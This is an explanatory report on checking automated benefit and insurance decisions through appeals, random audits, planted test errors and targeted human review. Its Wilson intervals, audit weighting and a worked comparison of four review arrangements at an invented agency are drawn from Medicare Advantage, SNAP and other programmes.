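Whoever hears an appeal should not have taken part in the first decision. The Medicare Advantage rule, which the legal site Chan Robles reproduces, requires this. If the insurer called the treatment medically unnecessary, a physician with suitable expertise must decide the appeal. If the insurer misses the deadline for an urgent appeal, the delay counts as a refusal. The insurer then has 24 hours to send the file to the independent body, so the patient doesn't have to start again.

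The new decision-maker needs the full review file, including the claimant's own account, and the power to ask for more evidence. The agency should record why each appeal succeeded. If it succeeded because of new documents, the first reviewer probably should have asked for them. If the documents were already in the file, she overlooked or misjudged them. The inspector general found insurers demanding records they already had, including a patient's history with a drug.

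Appeal bodies also need the power to reopen similar cases. During the inspector general's audit, one insurer traced a refused $108 physiotherapy claim to a programming fault that may have affected 163 other payment requests. An appeal might have corrected only the $108 claim. The appeal officer at the benefits agency should therefore be able to order a search for every decision with the same cause, including decisions about people who never complained.

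Even when an appeal succeeds, the wait can do harm. Patients usually stay in hospital while insurers consider an appeal about their next stage of care, often for five or six days, and HealthDay notes that the longer stay raises their risk of infections and falls. An agency that relies on appeals to fix its errors leaves claimants to bear this kind of harm.

### Estimate missed errors with a random audit

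A random audit includes people who never appeal. The benefits agency already samples 20 unflagged decisions a day, or 400 in 20 working days. If auditors establish the right answers for all 400 and find that six decisions were wrong, the estimated error rate is 6/400, or 1.5 per cent.

Another sample of 400 might contain three errors or ten, so the agency also needs an interval. With p for the share of errors found and n for the sample size, the Wilson method gives the 95 per cent interval as

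(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

With six errors in a sample of 400, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.2 per cent. The agency made 18,000 unflagged decisions in those 20 days, so the best estimate is that 270 were wrong, but there could be as few as 120 or as many as 580. Even if the sample had contained no errors, the true rate could still be almost 1 per cent.

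The interval allows for chance but not for the auditors' own mistakes, which matter a lot when errors are rare. If auditors wrongly marked 1 per cent of correct decisions as errors, they would report about four false errors in 400 decisions. If they missed 30 per cent of the real errors, as the agency's reviewers do, six detected errors would mean there were really eight or nine. So auditors need more time and better evidence than ordinary reviewers, and a second auditor should check their findings.

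The agency should audit reviewed decisions as well. Suppose auditors also take 400 of the month's 2,000 flagged cases and compare the software's decision, the reviewer's decision and the right answer in each. They find that the software got 48 wrong. Reviewers corrected 34 of these, a catch rate of 71 per cent, and missed 14. They also changed seven correct decisions to wrong ones, so 21 of the 400 were wrong after review.

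Pooling the two samples would give 27 errors in 800, or 3.4 per cent, which is too high because the agency audited a larger share of flagged cases. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that averages like this stay biased however many audits an organisation does, if it is more likely to audit suspicious cases. Ao and colleagues correct the bias by weighting each audited case by the inverse of its chance of selection. The agency audited one flagged case in five and one unflagged case in 45, so the estimate for the month is 21 × 5 + 6 × 45 = 375 errors in 20,000 cases, or 1.9 per cent. This works only if every case has some chance of selection, which is why Ao and colleagues would keep a routine level of review even where the software looks reliable.

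At half an hour each, 800 audits would occupy more than three people for the month. The agency could save time by auditing fewer of the flagged cases.

An audit also has to examine decisions, not only the rules behind them. Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, reports that the company's latest review found minor problems in how its insurance arm develops medical policies, but did not evaluate how it applies them. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 per cent of Medicare Advantage requests in 2024, the highest share among the large insurers that KFF compared. The share may be high partly because UnitedHealth requires approval less often, but a review of written policies can't settle the question. In the inspector general's sample of refused payments, 18 per cent met the rules. Most of these were refused because staff had overlooked something or someone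 had programmed the system wrongly, which good policies would not have prevented.

### When the right answer is disputed or late

Experts may disagree about whether a decision was wrong. The inspector general's team gave its reviewers a written protocol and trained them to use it. Coding specialists checked cases against administrative rules, and a physician examined cases that depended on medical need. If the physician thought the treatment was necessary, or was unsure, a panel of three physicians discussed the case. The team then counted the treatment as necessary only if the panel agreed that it was.

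If the first physician thought the treatment unnecessary and didn't ask for a consultation, the denial stood without going to a panel. Insurers therefore couldn't easily accuse the audit of exaggerating, but 13 per cent was probably an underestimate, because the panel could remove apparent errors but seldom add any. The benefits agency can avoid this bias by also sending a second auditor a random share of the decisions that the first auditor judged correct.

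Sometimes the rule itself is unclear. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. Medicare had no such requirement, but its guidance didn't settle whether insurers could add one. Auditors should report such cases separately and send them to whoever is responsible for the rule. If six of the 400 decisions are clearly wrong and four are disputed, the agency should publish an error rate of 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, plus the usual margin for sampling error.

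Other answers arrive months later, for instance when an employer confirms someone's earnings. The agency must not count pending cases as correct. If 100 of the 400 cases are still open and the other 300 include six errors, the error rate among resolved cases is 2 per cent. The open cases may well be harder.

By the time all the answers are in, the software may have changed. Deng proves that old audits can't guarantee anything about today's error rate unless the organisation assumes some limit on how fast that rate can change. A simplified version of the resulting test is

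upper end of the interval + assumed monthly change × average age of the evidence in months ≤ highest acceptable error rate

Suppose the agency accepts an error rate of at most 4 per cent and assumes that the rate rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points a month. If the upper end of the estimate was 3.2 per cent three months ago, the agency adds 0.6 points to get 3.8 per cent, and the software can continue. If the same estimate is five months old, the total is 4.2 per cent, and the cases go back to human reviewers until newer answers arrive. The weak point is the 0.2 figure, because the agency has to choose it before seeing the results and a sudden change in the law could make it far too low.

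### Plant errors to measure the catch rate

Audits find few real errors, and each takes work to confirm. When the agency plants an error, it knows the right answer from the start.

Airports have long tested screeners this way. Threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. The software then tells the screener whether she caught it, so the test is also practice. Undercover testers also carry mock weapons through the checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners caught three, or 4 per cent (95 per cent Wilson interval, about 1.5 to 12 per cent). The testers were trying to beat the system, so the figure doesn't measure how often screeners miss an ordinary passenger's knife, but it was so low that 70 tests were enough to show a serious problem.

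A projected image tests whether the screener reads the X-ray correctly, while an undercover tester also tests the scanners, the searches and whether staff act on a suspicion. The benefits agency can likewise put a false address into a copy of an old case and see whether the reviewer notices, or invent a claimant with a working telephone number and see whether anyone calls.

If the agency plants two errors a day for 20 days and reviewers catch 28 of the 40, the catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 55 to 82 per cent. That is precise enough to detect whether reviewers are missing most errors, but not to compare two reviewers. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to between 63 and 76 per cent.

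The hardest part of planting errors is making them realistic, because designers can plant only the errors they think of, and these are often easier to spot than real ones. For example, someone who believed in income averaging would not have planted a Robodebt debt as a mistake. The agency should therefore copy errors that audits and appeals have uncovered, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. It should also avoid planting too many, because a reviewer who sees a planted error every hour may do better than usual.

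Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. The agency could agree with them or their union to use the results to improve files, training and workload, and not to discipline anyone over a single miss. Secret tests that lead to punishment would give reviewers a reason to override anything doubtful, which would raise the catch rate but also overturn correct decisions. The agency should track wrong overrides over the same period to see whether this is happening.

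A test should also never affect a real claimant's benefit. If a reviewer approves a planted decision, the system must stop it from taking effect, just as the dangerous command in Anthropic's study could not run.

Reviewers will eventually learn to recognise tests. Invented claimants may have oddly tidy files or always appear on Mondays, and reviewers tell each other what they notice. It helps to vary the planted errors and retire them after use. The best check is to compare the share of planted errors that reviewers catch with the share of similar real errors that audits show they catch. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the planted errors and 50 per cent of the real ones, the planted errors are probably too easy or recognisable as tests, and the agency should rely on the audit.

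### Decide what each result will change

The agency should choose its responses before the results arrive, or managers will be tempted to explain away the bad ones.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Some reviewers miss errors that colleagues catch with the same file and time | Retrain those reviewers |
| Reviewers correct errors only after the harm, or decide before the decisive evidence arrives | Move the review point |
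| Reviewers note a doubt but approve anyway, or their corrections don't take effect | Change who has authority, or remove the penalty for using it |
| An audit or appeal reveals a rule error | Correct the rule and reopen past cases |
| The error rate is above the agreed limit, or a repeated fault could do serious harm | Suspend the system |
| Review still costs more than it saves after an attempt to repair it | End that review |

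Retraining reviewers is often the wrong response to missed errors, though it is the easiest to order. If every reviewer misses the same error, the file probably lacks the evidence, or the reviewers don't have time to look for it.

After a rule is corrected, another audit should follow. The inspector general found that insurers had refused treatment using criteria that Medicare didn't have. One refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Since 2024, a federal rule has required insurers to follow Medicare's own criteria, according to KFF. The share of requests that insurers denied rose from 6.4 per cent in 2023 to 7.7 per cent in 2024, but the requests may have been weaker. Only a new random sample of denials could show whether fewer of them are wrong.

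Before suspending a system, the agency has to decide how much doubt to tolerate. For minor, reversible harm, it could wait until the whole interval is above the limit. If a wrong decision could make someone miss an operation, it should suspend that type of decision once the upper end of the interval passes the limit, and audit more cases while the software is off.

A review is worth ending when even a generous estimate of the share of errors it catches is below the break-even point. On the agency's earlier figures, reviewing a flagged case is worth the money only if reviewers catch at least about 26 per cent of the errors. If they caught four of 40 planted errors, the interval for that share would run from 4 to 23 per cent. If a second round after repairs gave the same result, the agency would do better to spend the money on cleaner records or more telephone calls to claimants. If the law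 requires the review, the agency has to redesign it instead. In either case, appeals and random audits must continue, because without them nobody would notice if the software got worse.

### Send the results outside the reviewing team

The head of the reviewing team shouldn't be the only person who receives these results, since they also reflect how well she has done her job. The technical owner needs to see the repeated faults, the head of legal needs the disputed rules, and the chief executive needs the error rates and the responses agreed in advance. An outside body, such as a regulator or public auditor, should get the same figures directly from the auditors, with enough detail to trace a problem to its source. In the nursing-facility study, the contractor naviHealth had handled half of all requests, and when people appealed its denials, insurers overturned 97 per cent of them. HHS OIG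 now wants Medicare's administrators to routinely collect data on every request, including the type of service and the contractor.

Claimants and the public should get counts as well as percentages. American insurers must publish the share of denials that they overturn on appeal, but not the number of appeals. As KFF points out, an insurer that reports 0 per cent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

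## A worked comparison of four review arrangements

The invented benefits agency can now combine these methods and compare complete ways of using its reviewers. It still makes 1,000 decisions a day, 30 of them wrong, and its ten reviewers have 3,600 minutes between them. It considers four arrangements:

- Quick checks: the ten reviewers look at all 1,000 decisions, for 3.6 minutes each.
- Full review: the agency hires 57 more people, and the 67 reviewers spend 20 minutes on every decision.
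- Targeted review: the ten reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of the 150 decisions that the software rates as riskiest.
- Review with audit: the ten reviewers take the 120 riskiest decisions, audit 30 of the others at random, and record the cause of every error. They trace ten errors a day to one rule, and the official responsible for it corrects it.

The catch rates, the wrong-override rates, the shares of errors in the riskiest cases and the effect of the rule change are assumptions, and the other figures are calculated from them.

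| | Quick checks | Full review | Targeted review | Review with audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 10 | 67 | 10 | 10 |
| Utilisation | 100% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Catch rate (assumed) | 25% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong-override rate (assumed) | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions before review | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Share of them in the reviewed cases (assumed for the last two) | 100% | 100% | 60% | 55% |
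| Wrong decisions reviewed | 30 | 30 | 18 | 11 |
| Right decisions reviewed | 970 | 970 | 132 | 109 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 22.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Wrong overrides | 9.7 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Errors that nobody reviews | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| **Wrong decisions left** | **32.2** | **28.4** | **20.0** | **14.5** |

Quick checks leave more wrong decisions than no review. They also use every minute the reviewers have, so the first busy day would start a backlog. Under full review, people correct 21 errors but make 19 right decisions wrong, so the 57 extra reviewers remove a net total of fewer than two errors a day. Targeted review does better because its reviewers see more than half of the errors and only 132 of the 970 right decisions.

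The last column leaves out the 30 audited cases, which contain an error only about once every three days. If auditors made mistakes as often as ordinary reviewers and could change decisions alone, they would correct 0.2 errors a day but turn 0.6 right decisions into wrong ones, leaving about 15 wrong decisions instead of 14.5. A second person should therefore confirm an audit finding before anyone acts on it.

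The least certain assumption is probably how much the catch rate rises with time. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers looked for planted wrong figures in drafts. They caught none without looking anything up, 32 per cent with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all with nine. People may behave differently, but staff from 15 states who run SNAP, the American food benefit programme, raised a similar concern at a meeting described in Better Government Lab's *QC Data Workshop* (2026). One participant said that checking income alone took about five minutes, and the group was unsure whether a review that short finds and fixes errors.

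### How much the rule change contributes

Any of the arrangements could include the rule change, so a fair comparison applies it to all of them. In the table, we assume that the 120 riskiest cases contain 55 per cent of the errors both before and after the change.

| | Wrong decisions left, old rule | Wrong decisions left, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Quick checks | 32.2 | 24.8 |
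| Full review | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| Targeted review | 20.0 | 14.4 |
| Review with audit | 20.5 | 14.5 |

The whole advantage of review with audit over targeted review comes from the rule change. Correcting the rule and employing no reviewers would leave 20 wrong decisions, the same number as targeted review by ten people leaves under the old rule. Once the rule is corrected, full review does more harm than good because there are fewer errors to catch.

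The random audit is still worth having because it can help find the faulty rule. If the software were confident about all ten of the rule's errors, none would be among the riskiest cases, and targeted review would never reveal the problem. The random audit would include about seven of the rule's errors over 20 working days, though auditors would still have to recognise that the rule was at fault.

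The audit also takes little of value away from targeted review. After the rule change, the 30 cases a day that it displaces would contain about one error, a 3.3 per cent chance each. That is below the break-even chance of about 5.1 per cent for a 20-minute review, so those cases wouldn't be worth reviewing anyway.

North Carolina found a repeated fault like this in its SNAP records. Entering a new rent did not end the old one, so some households had two or three rents on file, which raised their benefits. According to Route Fifty's *Inside North Carolina’s efforts to reduce SNAP payment error rates* (2026), officials stopped the deductions from accumulating, which led to the closure of more than 2,000 cases. The system now prompts caseworkers to choose whether to end the old rent, and they have used its one-click option over 20,000 times.

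### Tests of the assumptions

Changing one assumption at a time can change the order of the arrangements. The last column keeps the corrected rule throughout.

| Assumption | Full review | Targeted review | Review with audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 28.4 | 20.0 | 14.5 |
| Risk score no better than chance | 28.4 | 29.8 | 20.7 |
| Catch rate of 40% | 37.4 | 25.4 | 17.8 |
| Wrong-override rate of 0.2% | 10.9 | 17.7 | 12.5 |

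Targeted review achieves almost nothing if the risk score is useless, which is a realistic danger. The US Department of Agriculture tested tools that states use to pick SNAP cases for extra review. Its *Understanding Risk Assessment in SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports that the tools in Kansas and Missouri were not effective at identifying cases with errors. Rhode Island's tool was effective, but it also flagged many correct cases.

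The score doesn't have to be very good, though. On average, 150 cases chosen at random would contain 15 per cent of the errors, and targeted review beats full review once the 150 selected cases contain more than about 21 per cent. Some errors are far more concentrated than that. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), the 5 per cent of hiring decisions with the highest bias scores included 55 per cent of the candidates harmed by bias. Benefit errors have more varied causes, so the agency should use its own records to measure what share of errors the selected cases contain.

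Risky cases may also be harder to correct. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ranking 720 answers to finance and science questions, half of them wrong, when there was time to review only a fifth. One ranked answers by risk alone, and the other also considered how serious an error was and how easily someone could repair it. Both selected about 40 per cent of the wrong answers, but 88 per cent of all the wrong answers stayed uncorrected with the first ranking and 72 per cent with the second. The study used fixed rules in place of human reviewers, so the size of the difference may not be the same with people. The agency can apply the idea by giving a doubtful payslip, which a reviewer can check, priority over a vague suspicion of fraud, which she probably can't.

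The case for hiring is strongest when reviewers rarely override right decisions. If they override only one right decision in 500, full review leaves about 11 wrong decisions, fewer than either smaller arrangement, but it needs nearly seven times the staff. At 80 cents a minute, the 57 extra reviewers cost about $16,400 a day, or roughly $2,400 for each additional error avoided compared with targeted review and $10,400 compared with review with audit. At the earlier figure of $1,000 per error, the agency should not hire them. For patients awaiting surgery, where an error might cost $10,000, full review would be worth considering.

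A real programme suggests that reviewers wrongly override somewhere between 0.2 and 2 per cent of the decisions they check. American law requires reviewers to check at least half of new disability awards before they take effect, although people rather than software make the first decisions. Reviewers returned 4.1 per cent of the 354,496 awards they checked in the 2024 financial year, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. The administration expected about 5,700 of the returned awards to become refusals, but only about 3,100 to remain refusals after appeals. If every refusal overturned on appeal was the reviewers' mistake, they wrongly overrode about 0.7 per cent of the awards they checked. The true rate could be lower, because appeals can succeed on new evidence, or higher,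 because some people never appeal.

At a rate of 0.7 per cent, the invented agency would be left with 15.8 wrong decisions under full review, 18.3 under targeted review and 13.1 under review with audit. The disability programme may keep its rate down by sending doubtful awards back to the office that made them. Fewer than four in ten of the returned awards end as refusals, so a reviewer's doubt doesn't decide the case.

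Reviewers can also be much less accurate than the agency assumes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos rejected 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. If benefit reviewers overrode decisions at those rates, even targeted review would leave 35 wrong decisions, five more than with no review. But the experts often disagreed with the AI without changing their own ratings, so the comparison probably overstates the harm from review.

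Wrong overrides are easy to leave out of such a comparison. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated review before payment in American states, which from October 2027 must pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their payment errors reach 6 per cent. Getting below that limit typically cost about seven times as much when cases were reviewed by risk score alone as when the score was combined with AI that pointed reviewers to specific discrepancies. Part of this advantage comes from the assumptions that checking one part of a file took ten minutes and succeeded half of the time, while checking an AI flag took five minutes and corrected a real error 80 per cent of the time.

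The simulation had no wrong overrides, so more review could raise costs but never reduce accuracy. Without wrong overrides, full review at the invented agency would leave 9 wrong decisions and targeted review would leave 17, so the agency would conclude that reviewing everything was the most accurate choice.

There is also a case for shorter reviews of more files. *Is This Working?* (Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues) recommends that states check only the parts of a SNAP file where errors are easiest to find and fix. In the 3,000 minutes that targeted review takes, the agency's reviewers could give 600 cases five minutes each. If those cases held 90 per cent of the errors and reviewers wrongly changed 1 per cent of the correct decisions, they would have to catch 58 per cent of the errors to match targeted review. They may be able to do that when they only have to add up two payslips, but five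 minutes is too short to trace a claimant whose address is wrong.

The agency can test this. Zielinskie and colleagues suggest using one method for even-numbered cases and another for odd-numbered ones, then comparing how many errors each finds. The agency should also audit both groups afterwards to count the wrong overrides.

### Who waits and who pays

If decisions wait for review, full review delays 1,000 people a day, and 970 of them gain nothing because the decisions about them were already right. Targeted review delays 150 people a day, and review with audit delays 120 if the audits happen after the decisions take effect.

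With ten reviewers sharing a queue at 83 per cent utilisation, a case waits only about six minutes on average for someone to open it. Missing evidence causes the long delays. Suppose that one careful review in five needs a document that takes five days to arrive. Full review would delay 200 of each day's cases by five days, targeted review would delay 30, and review with audit would delay 24. Quick checks would avoid this delay only because reviewers have no time to request documents.

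If the agency keeps someone insured during the review, it pays for that cover. A new applicant waits without cover unless the agency provides it temporarily. When nobody reviews a wrong decision, the person affected doesn't have to wait, but lives with the error until they appeal or an auditor finds it. This happens to 12 people a day under targeted review and nine under review with audit.

A badly chosen measure can hide wrong refusals and long waits. Better Government Lab's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) points out that states face no penalty for wrongly refusing or ending SNAP benefits. *What to Know About USDA's New SNAP Payment Error Rate for Arizona*, from the advocacy group Arizona Center for Economic Progress, makes the same complaint about delays. In a 2026 survey reported in APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy*, 15 of 38 states said they had reduced their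 focus on paying benefits on time to work on payment accuracy. The invented agency should therefore count wrong refusals and long waits alongside wrong payments.

### A specification for review with audit

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists what a review policy must specify, including the evidence reviewers receive, their competence, the actions they may take and when they must escalate. It also rules out relaxing a threshold after seeing the errors in a test. The agency should therefore set the numbers below before the first month begins.

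| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cases | The 120 riskiest decisions each day before they take effect, and 30 others at random afterwards. |
| Authority | Reviewers who have passed a test on benefit policy may confirm or correct a decision, request evidence or escalate. A second reviewer must agree to any correction that reduces a benefit, and to any change after an audit. |
| Deadline | Two working days, or ten if the reviewer has requested a document. |
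| Evidence | The source records, the rule applied, the data as they stood at the time, known faults and the claimant's own account. The reviewer telephones if nobody has confirmed the decisive fact. |
| Escalation | Three files with the same error in a week go to the technical owner, who has four working hours to respond. A suspected rule error goes to the head of legal, who has five working days, and then to the official who can change the rule. |
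| Default outcome | Existing insurance continues and new applicants get temporary cover. If nobody answers an escalation, the agency pauses that type of decision. |
| Measurement | Two planted errors a day, the random audit, wrong overrides, and waiting times by type of claimant. |
| Trigger: weak review | Reviewers catch nine or fewer of 40 planted errors in 20 working days. The agency redesigns the review, and ends it if the next 40 give the same result and the law allows. |
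| Trigger: hidden errors | Auditors find ten or more errors among 600 unflagged decisions in 20 working days. The agency suspends the types of decision responsible and audits more cases. |
| Trigger: useless risk score | Errors are no more common among flagged cases than in the audit. The agency stops using the score. |
| Trigger: delay | More than one case in 20 misses its deadline. The agency flags fewer cases or hires reviewers. |

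The limit of nine planted errors comes from the cost of review. Once the rule is correct, about 9 per cent of the flagged cases are wrong, and reviewing them is worth the cost only if reviewers catch at least 38 per cent of the errors. If they catch nine of the 40 planted errors, even the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for their catch rate is just below 38 per cent.

For the audit, the agency will accept an error rate of at most 3 per cent among unflagged decisions. It expects about six errors in 600 decisions. Ten would put the upper end of the interval just over the limit, and chance alone would produce ten or more in roughly one month in ten. Claimants keep their cover during a suspension, so a needless one is tolerable.

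All this work, including the audits, has to fit into the reviewers' day, as in Deng's procedure. Two planted errors and about five second opinions a day add 140 minutes, which brings utilisation to 87 per cent. If an audit turns out to take half an hour, the agency can do 20 a day in the time set aside for 30, but it must recalculate the limit of ten errors for the smaller sample.
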